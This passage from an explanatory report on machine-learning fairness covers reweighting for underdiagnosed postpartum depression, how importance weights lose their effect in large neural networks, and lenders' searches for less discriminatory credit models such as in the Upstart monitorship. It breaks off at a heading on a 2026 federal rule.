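Suppose instead that the records of the 1,600 women in group B are complete and 120 of them have depression. The data are the same as in the earlier example, so the formula gives the same weight of 2.18 and the model flags the same 100 women. This time only 45 of those 100 are ill, and the other 55 are false alarms. The model gives them a risk score of 64 percent, but their true risk is 45 percent.

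Kamiran-Calders weights would also cause missed cases in group A. A woman in that group with a true risk of 55 percent would get a score of 47 percent, and the model would not flag her. Ionescu and colleagues found this harm in their simulation with accurate labels.

No analysis of the records alone can settle the question, because both explanations predict the same records. A developer needs evidence from outside them:

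- Universal screening asks every patient the same questions, although some groups may answer them less openly.
- In a chart review, clinicians read patients' notes and look for symptoms that never became a diagnosis code. It can't find women who never came in.
- Diagnostic interviews with a random sample of women are the most reliable check and the most expensive. Interviews with 1,000 women from a group with a true rate of 15 percent would find about 150 cases. If half of those had a recorded diagnosis, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, and the right weight could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.6.

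In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) describe preparing a model for use in a New York health system. In the hospital's 2019 records, non-White patients were recorded as having postpartum depression at less than half the rate of White patients. In a wider network of hospitals, the rates were equal. The researchers first based Kamiran-Calders weights on the recorded rates, then on the published rate of one in seven. The published rate is an average for all women, so it doesn't show how much the groups differ.

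They rejected the weights mainly because the weighted models found far fewer of the recorded cases. In the 2019 data, a model retrained without race found 94 percent of them, while the weighted models found 66 to 72 percent. Every model used a threshold of 30 percent. Since the AUC hardly changed, a lower threshold for the weighted models would probably have recovered much of the loss.

The health system's reviewers also worried that doctors wouldn't know how to interpret race as a reason for a prediction, and the team chose the model without race. In the 2019 data, that model flagged non-White patients at 0.49 times the rate for White patients, almost exactly the ratio in the records. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if doctors underdiagnose non-White patients, the model could perpetuate the disparity.

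### Risks that are too high for everyone

Most postpartum models also correct for class imbalance, which distorts the scores of every group. With a base rate of 15 percent, balancing the classes turns a true risk of 5 percent into a score of about 23 percent. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and base rate, each repeated 2,000 times. The table compares their results for resampled data with the base-rate conversion formula.

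| Base rate | Median inflation in the simulation (log-odds) | Inflation by the formula | Score for a true risk of 5 percent, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 or more | 0.85 | 11% |
| 10% | 2.1 or more | 2.20 | 32% |
| 1% | 4.5 or more | 4.60 | 84% |

Discarding negatives also often lowered the AUC, especially when cases were rare, because the model had less data to learn from.

In their ovarian cancer study, van den Goorbergh and colleagues also calculated the net benefit of acting on the scores:

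net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients,

where t is the threshold for treatment. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. At thresholds of 30 percent and above, the models trained on resampled data did worse than that. By the conversion formula, a score of 30 percent from these models meant a true risk of only about 9 percent, so a doctor who followed them would have referred many women for specialist surgery without good reason.

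Later work extends the warning to other learning methods. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites a study by Welvaars and colleagues. In that study, resampling appeared to help some machine learning models rank cases better but often made them predict too many events.

Recalibration can repair most of the damage. The developer adds the same constant to the log-odds of each score so that the average prediction in the original data matches the observed rate. In the simulation, this almost eliminated the average error. But it can't correct scores that are too extreme at both ends, which SMOTE tended to produce.

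Scores can also be too high for other reasons. In *Postpartum depression*, researchers developed models on births from 1997 to 2012. Before recalibration, the models overpredicted, even more so for births from 2013 to 2018.

Recalibrating each group against records that undercount cases in one of them would undo the correction, lowering the scores of B's high-risk women from 64 percent back to 45 percent. Adjusting everyone's scores by a single constant would preserve the difference between the groups, but the average score would still be too low. The developer should instead recalibrate against labels from universal screening or interviews, even if those cover only a small sample.

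### The US rule on patient care decision tools

American hospitals also have a legal reason to look for these errors. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a machine learning model.

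Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule doesn't ban such inputs or set a numerical limit on disparities. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the duties concerning race were still in force at the end of that year. Hospitals may need to check for later amendments.

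The duty to search for tools depends on their inputs, which are a poor guide to this problem. A hospital that looks only for race among the inputs would miss a model that doesn't use race but has learned from records that undercount Black women's depression. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model. The health system that reviewed Liu and colleagues' model reached a similar view, and now gives more weight to differences in predictions and error rates than to whether a model contains a sensitive attribute.

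## Neural networks that stop responding to weights

A hospital could correct exactly for its unrecorded cases, train a large neural network with the corrected weights, and still get much the same decisions as without them. In the formula from the first section, a weight of w turns a probability of q into a score of wq / (wq + 1 − q), so the weight changes the score only if q is strictly between 0 and 1. Small models' estimates usually stay well inside that range, because people with the same records have different outcomes. But a large network may have far more adjustable parameters than there are training examples, and no two scans or medical notes are identical, so it can often fit every example, including the mislabelled ones. Its estimate of q is then close to 1 for each recorded positive and close to 0 for each recorded negative, and weighting barely changes the scores.

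### Five points and a line

What happens to new cases depends on where training puts the boundary between the classes. Take three negatives at (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, 0) and two positives at (4, 1) and (4, −1). A logistic regression has to separate them with a straight line. The points are symmetrical, so the best line is vertical, and the log-odds for a point with horizontal position x are

s × (x − m),

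where m is the position of the line and s is its steepness, or how quickly the model becomes confident on either side.

Any line between 0 and 4 classifies all five points correctly. Once the line is there, a larger s lowers the loss on every point, so training keeps increasing s and never reaches a best value. Here is the best position of the line at several values of s, with and without a weight of 20 on the positives.

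| Steepness | Line without weights | Line with a weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Early in training, the weight makes a large difference. The classifier flags a new case at 1.5 when the steepness is 1 or 2, as someone who chose a weight of 20 would expect, but no longer flags it when the steepness reaches 5.

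When s is large, the loss on a point shrinks exponentially with its distance from the line, and the best line balances the pull of the nearest points on each side:

20 × exp(−s(4 − m)) = exp(−sm), so m = 2 − log(20) / (2s).

The formula divides the logarithm of the weight by a steadily growing number, so even a weight of a million would move the line by only 0.14 at a steepness of 50. There is also very little loss left to reweight. At a steepness of 5, with the line at 2, the total weighted loss of all five points is about 0.002.

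The line ends up as far as possible from the nearest points of both classes. This is called the maximum-margin boundary, and its position depends on where those points are, not on their weights. If there were also a positive at (0, 0), among the negatives, no line could classify every point correctly. A very large s would then produce a very confident wrong prediction for at least one point, so s would settle at a finite value and the weight would have a lasting effect.

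### Cats and dogs

Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, approaches this boundary in linear models. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave similarly ("importance weighting" is another name for reweighting). They trained an image network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Each network went through the training data 1,000 times, and they repeated every weighting with nine random starting points.

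In the early passes, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. On average, 82 percent of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78 percent of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of its nine networks, which smooths out chance differences. Still, changing the weights by a factor of more than 65,000 seems to have mattered no more than changing the starting point.

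Deliberately mislabelling 5 percent of the training images made little difference, because the network fitted the wrong labels too. Weights also did not make up for a shortage of one class. When the researchers removed many of the cats or dogs and reduced the weight of the other class to match, the network still favoured the class with more images.

The effect of the weights fades slowly, however. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of positive predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers usually stop after three or four.

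*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained why the effect of weighting fades once a network can separate its training data.

### The worst-served group

The main fairness question is whether weights still help a small group. Researchers often measure this by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. Each group is a combination of outcome and attribute, such as blond men. The accuracy for blond men is the share of them whom the model recognises as blond, and 100 percent minus that share is their false negative rate.

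In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used two image collections that became standard tests. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

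The researchers compared ordinary training with two ways of favouring small groups. One gives every group the same total weight. The other, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), keeps shifting weight during training to the groups with the highest loss, much as the reductions method learns its costs. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
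|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary training, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Equal group weights, tuned penalty and stopping | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |

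The ordinary network classified at least 99.9 percent of the training images correctly in every group. On CelebA, group DRO therefore had almost no loss left to shift weight towards, and made no difference. It worked on both collections once the researchers stopped the network from fitting every image, either by ending training early or by penalising large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual. But these measures made ordinary training worse for the small groups, because a network that cannot fit every image and is trained without weights fails on the rare ones.

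Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, then varied the size of the network, always giving the groups equal total weight. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the worst group. As the networks grew, their average error fell, but their error in the worst group rose to more than 60 percent. Under these weights, each blond man counted about 52 times as much as a dark-haired woman.

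The researchers attribute this to a large network's tendency to learn the solution that requires the least memorising. In Waterbirds, the network can classify images by background and memorise the 240 birds that appear against the wrong one. It can also classify them by the bird itself, but if birds are harder to recognise than backgrounds, it has to memorise many more images. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so the weights cannot favour either one. Classifying by background fails on new images of waterbirds on land because the network has not memorised them.

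### Stopping early and penalising steepness

The five points show why early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters work. Early stopping ends training while the steepness is still low, and the penalty keeps it low however long training lasts. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, switches off random parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that it did not restore the effect of the weights.

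Neither remedy gives a weight of 20 its intended effect. In the example, the same weight puts the line at 1.23 if training stops at a steepness of 2 and at 1.70 if it stops at 5. Byrd and Lipton ask how anyone could choose the right penalty for a given weight in a principled way, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still describes the strength of the weights' effect as dependent on unrelated settings. An agency that has settled on a cost ratio therefore can't just enter it as a weight. The developer has to try different settings and measure the resulting errors on held-out cases.

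### Discarding the common cases

Removing examples can move the boundary even when the network fits every training example, because it can remove the points nearest the boundary. If the developer deletes the negatives at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the nearest remaining negative is at −2, and the line moves from 2 to 1. Duplicating the positives doesn't move any points, so its effect fades just as the effect of weights does. Duplicating and discarding are therefore not interchangeable in a large network, although the first section treated them as if they were.

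In the 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of the images. A large network trained on these had an error rate of 15.1 percent in the worst group and 11.1 percent on average. The best reweighted network, which was very small and trained on all the images, had error rates of 25.6 and 11.3 percent. Discarding images also reduces the number that a network has to memorise if it ignores the shortcut.

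In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested how well such simple methods work on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, one for detecting toxic comments and one, MultiNLI, for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The figures below are averages over the four datasets.

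| | Worst-group accuracy | Drop with weak regularisation | Drop if the developer picks the model by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 9.4 points | 15.6 points |
| Discarding to equal classes | 69.6% | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Equal group weights | 78.4% | 12.0 | 17.2 |
| Discarding to equal groups | 78.8% | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 10.3 | 14.9 |

With weak regularisation, meaning a small penalty and no early stopping, the weights lost most of their advantage, while discarding examples until the groups were equal in size worked almost as well as before. Training with this method was also about seven times as fast as with group DRO. Discarding examples to balance only the classes did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because it can remove most of an already tiny group.

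Group DRO's lead comes almost entirely from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0 percent and equal group weights reached 69.6 percent. The misleading clue in that dataset is a word in the second sentence, such as "never", that suggests a contradiction. Few of the sentences contain such a word, so Idrissi and colleagues suspect that strict balancing gives up too much useful data to remove a minor shortcut.

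Discarding examples to make the groups equal in size can leave too few to train on. With 56 examples in the smallest of four groups, a balanced dataset has only 224. That was enough for a network that had already learned to recognise objects from a large general collection of photographs. A hospital or welfare office with a few dozen recorded cases in one group, like those described earlier, may have no comparable network to start from.

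### Changing the loss itself

Another remedy changes the loss in a way that doesn't fade. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compare three possible changes in one formula. For an example with score f and label y, which is +1 or −1, the loss is

ω × log(1 + exp(ι) × exp(−Δ × y × f)).

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an offset added to the score and Δ is a factor that multiplies it. Each can differ by class, group or both. When the scores are large, the exponential term z is small and log(1 + z) is almost equal to z, so the offset has the same effect as a weight of exp(ι) and fades in the same way. The factor multiplies the score inside the exponential, so it keeps its effect as the score grows. Kini and colleagues prove this for linear models with separable data.

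Suppose the developer sets Δ to 1/3 for the positives and 1 for the negatives. A positive then has to be three times as far from the line as a negative to have the same loss. With the original five points, the line tends towards 1, which is three units from the positives and one from the nearest negatives. Longer training doesn't move it away from there.

This method, known as a margin loss, has drawbacks. At the start of training, when all scores are near zero, a factor of 1/3 acts like a weight of 1/3, so it initially works against the class it is meant to help. Kini and colleagues add an offset to counter this. The factor also has no simple connection to a cost ratio, because it sets relative distances from the training points, and the number of people those distances affect depends on the data.

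### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Logit adjustment is closer to the cost ratios of the earlier sections. A logit is the raw score that a network gives each class before converting the scores to probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, train the network as usual and then choose the class y with the highest value of

f_y(x) − τ × log π_y,

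where f_y(x) is the logit, π_y is the share of the training data in class y, and τ is a number to tune. With τ at 1, a class that makes up 1 percent of the data gains 4.6 and one that makes up 99 percent gains 0.01. For two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold for a cost ratio of 99. An agency that wanted a ratio of 20 would add log 20, or 3.0, to the log-odds instead.

Because the adjustment comes after training, training can't undo it, but steepness still limits its effect. Adding 3.0 to the log-odds in the five-point example moves the line from 2 to 1.40 at a steepness of 5, but only to 1.94 at a steepness of 50. A network that has fitted all its training data is usually much too confident about new cases, so few of its scores are close enough to the threshold for the official cost ratio to change the decision. Menon and colleagues therefore recommend either calibrating the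 scores first, for example by dividing all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out cases, or tuning τ. For a yes-or-no decision, the developer can also tune the threshold, as in the first section.

Menon and colleagues also put the offset into the loss during training. They argue that this requires a larger margin between rare and common classes. Kini and colleagues' proof implies that the effect fades if a linear model trains for long enough, but both claims can hold if training stops before then.

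Moving a boundary can't supply information the network never learned. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes each class looks the same in training and in use. A handful of training examples may not show how varied a rare class is. It is also easy to correct for class imbalance twice by combining logit adjustment with resampling. In an experiment with 100 kinds of image, some of them 100 times as common as others, *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that adding resampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rare classes from 26.1 to 31.4 percent but lowered it on the common classes from 62.4 to 48.7 percent.

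### Occupations from biographies

Weights can still work well with pretrained language models, which have already learned from large amounts of general text. In *Balancing the Scales*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024) predicted people's occupations from 393,423 online biographies covering 28 occupations, a task similar to one that recruitment software might perform. They measured fairness by calculating the gap between the shares of men and women in each occupation whom the model identified correctly, then averaging these gaps in a way that emphasises large ones.

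Each biography's weight was 1 divided by twice the share of that person's gender in the occupation. About 9 percent of the nurses were men, so each male nurse had a weight of 5.5 and each female nurse 0.55. The researchers left BERT unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output, for ten passes. The weights reduced the gap from 16.4 to 7.1 points and lowered accuracy from 81.0 to 80.1 percent. A small classifier probably can't fit every biography, so it has to make trade-offs, which the weights influence.

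An earlier team had used weights that were equivalent in theory and reported a gap of 13.9 points with an accuracy of 75.7 percent. Eshuijs and colleagues also applied the weights to a different learning algorithm, which overcorrected, going from recognising female nurses better to recognising male nurses better. Equivalent weights can therefore leave a gap of about 7 points or about 14, or reverse the gap, depending on the rest of the training.

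Weights can also remain useful when the whole language model is trained, provided training is brief. When Idrissi and colleagues trained all of BERT on the toxic comments, its worst-group accuracy was 61.3 percent without weights and 72.0 percent with equal group weights. The best weighted model had stopped training after three passes through the data.

More recent work lets the weights change during training. In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) calculate each example's weight from the model's score for the recorded label and its highest score for any label. After each step, they use a small batch of validation data to adjust how much easy, moderate and hard examples count. They report higher accuracy both with and without pretraining, and smaller fairness gaps on census income data. However, they focus mainly on mislabelled examples, so the results are limited evidence of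 whether a weight chosen for legal reasons will have its intended effect.

BERT is much smaller than the language models of 2026, so these numbers may not apply to them. Whether weights keep their effect depends more on how closely the model fits its training data than on pretraining. A developer who trains a small classifier on a large model's output can expect weights to matter. One who retrains the large model on a few thousand past decisions may find that it fits them all within a few passes, and the weights might then lose their effect much sooner than they did in BERT. An agency that only gives the model written instructions has no training examples to weight.

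### What a compliance file should contain

A record that a developer applied weights is therefore no evidence that any decision changed. Records for the large CelebA networks would have listed a correct weight for every group, but the networks still misclassified most of the blond men.

A better test is to train the model again with every weight set to 1 and compare the two models' decisions on held-out people, group by group. The developer should train both versions from several random starting points, because networks can disagree on many cases by chance alone. If the weighted and unweighted models differ no more than two unweighted ones do, the weights have had no effect. If they differ more, the error rates in each group show whether the change was in the intended direction. The file should also record the length of training and the strength of any penalty, since a routine update that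 trains longer could undo the effect even if the weights are unchanged.

This test requires knowing the protected attribute of each held-out person. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, every method lost at least 10 points of worst-group accuracy when the researchers chose the final model by average accuracy. An organisation that can lawfully collect this data for only a few thousand people would probably do better to keep it for choosing and checking the model than to use it all for calculating weights.

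## Consumer credit: the search for a less discriminatory model

Lenders in the United States have long compared versions of a credit model to see how each would treat different groups. They do this mainly because a lender can lose a disparate impact case at the third step if there is a less discriminatory alternative. That alternative is usually another model, so a careful lender looks for one before a regulator or a plaintiff does. The legal pressure to do this weakened in 2026, when the federal consumer finance regulator stopped recognising disparate impact claims over credit.

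### How lenders search

A thorough search begins with the lender's past loans, split into three parts. On the first part, the lender trains many versions of its model. One version might give extra weight to loans that members of a disadvantaged group repaid, and another might leave out an input. Others might add a fairness penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction error + γ × gap in approval rates.

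When γ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger γ trades more accuracy for a smaller gap, much as larger multipliers do in the reductions method. The lender measures each version's predictive power and adverse impact ratio on the second part of the data and plots one against the other. It discards any version that another beats on both measures, chooses one of the rest, and checks that choice on the third part.

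Most real searches are simpler. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most said they mainly removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few trained thousands of versions and picked the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original.

Methods that use race during training are less common because many lenders fear that this would be disparate treatment (see the section on hiring). Many firms don't let model developers see data on race, or even the results of the disparity tests. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Another firm gives its developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, since 150 runs might let them work out the hidden racial data.

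### Three models and five rules

Suppose a lender has 8,000 applicants in group A and 2,000 in group B, and its search leaves three models to choose from. The lender currently uses Model 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Approval rate, group A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate, group B | 42% | 48% | 54% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
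| Approved applicants in group B | 840 | 960 | 1,080 |
| Expected yearly profit | $10.0m | $9.9m | $9.4m |

Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 costs about $830 for each additional approval in group B, and moving from Model 2 to Model 3 costs about $4,170 for each. The plot can't show which of these costs the lender has to pay.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several tolerances that lenders use. For this example, suppose the margin of error on Model 1's AUC is 0.8 points either way and the lender's previous model had an AUC of 0.770.

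| An alternative is acceptable if its AUC is | Fairest acceptable model |
|---|---|
| at least as high as the current model's | Model 1 |
| no more than 1 point lower | Model 2 |
| within the current model's margin of error | Model 2 |
| no more than 2 points lower | Model 3 |
| higher than the previous model's | Model 3 |

Legal wording doesn't settle which model the lender should use either. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", which, read strictly, leaves the lender with Model 1. In 2013 the federal housing department declined to adopt that phrase and asked only whether another practice could serve the lender's interests, a test that Model 3 might meet. Neither wording sets a numerical threshold.

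When a lender hasn't set how much performance it will give up for a fairer model, the people who build the models often win the argument over whether to adopt one. One specialist told Black and colleagues about modellers who rejected alternatives that scored 0.48 and 0.49 on a measure of predictive power because the current model scored 0.50. Yet some lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it. It is hard to see why a loss too small to justify retraining should rule out a fairer model.

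### The alternative at Upstart

Upstart's platform assesses personal loan applicants for banks and investors. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of educational data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model as an independent monitor.

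Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the threshold at which the monitor would search for a less discriminatory model. The monitor then tried many combinations of inputs and settings, without reweighting any examples. It compared the two models that stood out with Upstart's existing model, using Upstart's own error measure, on which lower is better.

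| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their expected annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models raised the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. The monitor withheld the exact ratios to protect confidential information, so outsiders can't calculate what each additional approval would have cost. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained from either model, while its partners would have borne the expected losses.

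The monitor considered Model 2 a viable alternative and would probably have recommended it, but Upstart replaced the existing model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore asked Upstart to apply the same standard to future models, and Upstart refused.

### How close is close enough?

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how to judge a small loss of accuracy. The monitor asked whether the alternative model's average error fell within the range the existing model might plausibly produce on similar data, which it put at 10 points either way. Upstart tested both models on the same parts of the data and asked whether the alternative was reliably worse.

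These tests can give opposite results. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts of the data are 170, 190, 200, 210 and 230 points. The average is 200, with a standard error of 10, so the monitor's range is 190 to 210. An alternative with errors of 174, 195, 205, 215 and 235 averages 204.8, which is within that range. But it is worse on all five parts, and the average difference of 4.8 points has a standard error of only 0.2.

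Upstart's test is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate, because it compares both models on the same easy and difficult cases. But a difference can be certain and still too small to matter to a business. The monitor's range was supposed to account for this, but it does so badly because its width depends on how much data the lender has and how the lender divides them. The monitor acknowledged that with 15 parts instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points either way. A lender's business needs don't change when it measures its errors more precisely. A limit on lost profit would be closer to the legal question, although someone would still have to choose the limit.

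Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), describes the impasse. The monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative to be just as accurate as the existing model, but warned that lenders would then rarely if ever adopt one. Developers have already tuned the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so almost any change makes its score slightly worse.

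Model 2 could also have been judged only on how well it predicted default, which it did about as well as the existing model. Upstart's error measure combines the risk of default with the risk that a borrower repays early, which costs investors interest. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending. If early repayment isn't part of creditworthiness, Model 2 may not have lost any legally relevant accuracy. The monitor considered it unsettled which business interests are legitimate.

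The monitor also tested whether small differences in accuracy last over time. It trained a simpler model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the monitor had used data that included the later loans to decide which inputs to drop.

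Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every update and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It also adopted adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections during training. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents this approach as good for both fairness and accuracy, but the monitor did not verify the results. To limit costs, Upstart planned to use the method for disparate impact only when the ratio is below 0.80.

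Before the monitor began testing, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by average admission test scores and begun grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment for colleges that mainly serve one minority. If graduates of such a college earn 10 percent more than the average for similar colleges, the model treats the college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges. This removes the average difference between the two kinds of college from an input, much as Kamiran-Calders weights remove the average difference between groups from recorded outcomes.

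### Applicants who never got a loan

All these accuracy measurements come from people who received loans. Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, and this gap matters most for the people an alternative model would newly approve.

In the example with three models, Model 2 approves 120 people in group B whom Model 1 refuses. If the AUC comes from past borrowers, and Model 1 or something like it chose those borrowers, the data includes hardly anyone like these 120. If 108 of them would repay, Model 1 was wrong to refuse most of them, and Model 2 is better than it looks. If only 70 would, Model 2 is worse than it looks. The half-point difference in AUC would be the same in both cases.

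Upstart's figures have this problem too. To estimate profits, the monitor had to assume that the existing model's predictions were correct, so every disagreement between the models counted as a mistake by the alternative. The monitor also found signs that the existing model predicted too many defaults. The true loss from Model 2 could therefore have been smaller than 3.6 percent, or even zero.

Retraining doesn't solve this, because a group that the old model wrongly refused has no repayments for the new model to learn from. The tax researchers had random audits to fill a similar gap. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept more defaults, and some borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't repay.

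### When a fairer model exists

Upstart's two leading alternatives scored worse on its error measure. Whether lenders can expect to find an alternative that performs as well as their current model depends partly on how accurate that model is. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate how accurate a model must be before equalizing approval rates necessarily reduces its performance.

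Suppose 90 percent of 800 applicants in group A would repay and 80 percent of 200 applicants in group B would. A perfect model approves 720 people in A and 160 in B. The smallest change that equalises the approval rates is to approve 20 people in B who would default, which lowers accuracy to 98 percent. So for any model less than 98 percent accurate, some other set of decisions is at least as accurate and approves both groups at the same rate.

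This refutes the argument that a lender can never reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. But the better decisions might require knowing in advance who will default, and Laufer and colleagues warn that a usable model may not exist. By contrast, Menon and Williamson's result, described earlier, shows that if a model already makes the best possible use of its inputs, a fairness limit that changes any clear-cut decisions must reduce its accuracy.

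With limited data, many versions of a credit model can be about equally accurate and still disagree about individual applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that nearly every model with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that companies should make a reasonable effort to find it because plaintiffs are badly placed to do so.

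Finding the best alternative can be extremely hard. Laufer and colleagues prove this by relating it to the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up exactly to a given total, where each additional number doubles the possible combinations. Getting close to the total is much easier, and so is getting close to the smallest possible disparity, at least for a lender that knows the true repayment rate for every kind of applicant. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably fairer, a lender therefore can't easily argue that the search was too difficult.

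*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more exact method, which checks whether a less discriminatory model exists within set limits on the false negative and false positive rates. For models that add up points for each input, the method uses mixed-integer programming, a systematic search that can also prove that no solution exists. Tests on consumer finance data showed that ordinary ways of building models can produce unnecessary disparities. A proof that no alternative exists would help a lender in court, but it would cover only one type of model and one dataset.

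### Whether the gains last

A model that looks fairest among 100 candidates may look that way only by chance. Laufer and colleagues tested this by training 10,000 versions of each of several models, with different random samples of the training data or different random starting values. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in positive predictions on one set of people, and evaluated that version on another set. Here are the results for US census data on income, compared with the average version. Utility is a score that rewards true positives and penalises false positives.

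| Model and source of variation | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen version had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, different samples | −4.5 points | −1.1 points | 73% |
| Logistic regression, different samples | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, different samples | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Random forest, different starting values | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |

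The gap shrank for every model, and with random forests the search even improved utility. On a much smaller set of German credit records, no change in the gap was statistically significant. The chosen version turned out to have the smallest gap 0.4 to 1.8 percent of the time, about as often as a version picked at random from 100 would. The starting gap was also tiny, which left little to improve.

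Even the census results may look more certain than they are. The researchers redrew the candidate models 2,000 times but always tested them on the same people, so their significance tests don't account for chance in who was in the test set.

An honest search will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so Laufer and colleagues doubt that courts should punish lenders for having considered and rejected one. Plaintiffs, by contrast, may see data from after the model's launch and can choose an alternative that happens to fit them. As an extreme example, a "model" that lists everyone who repaid would be perfectly accurate on past loans but useless for new ones. Laufer and colleagues would have courts ask how well an alternative could reasonably be expected to perform on new applicants, given what the lender knew when it built its own model.

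### The 2026 federal rule

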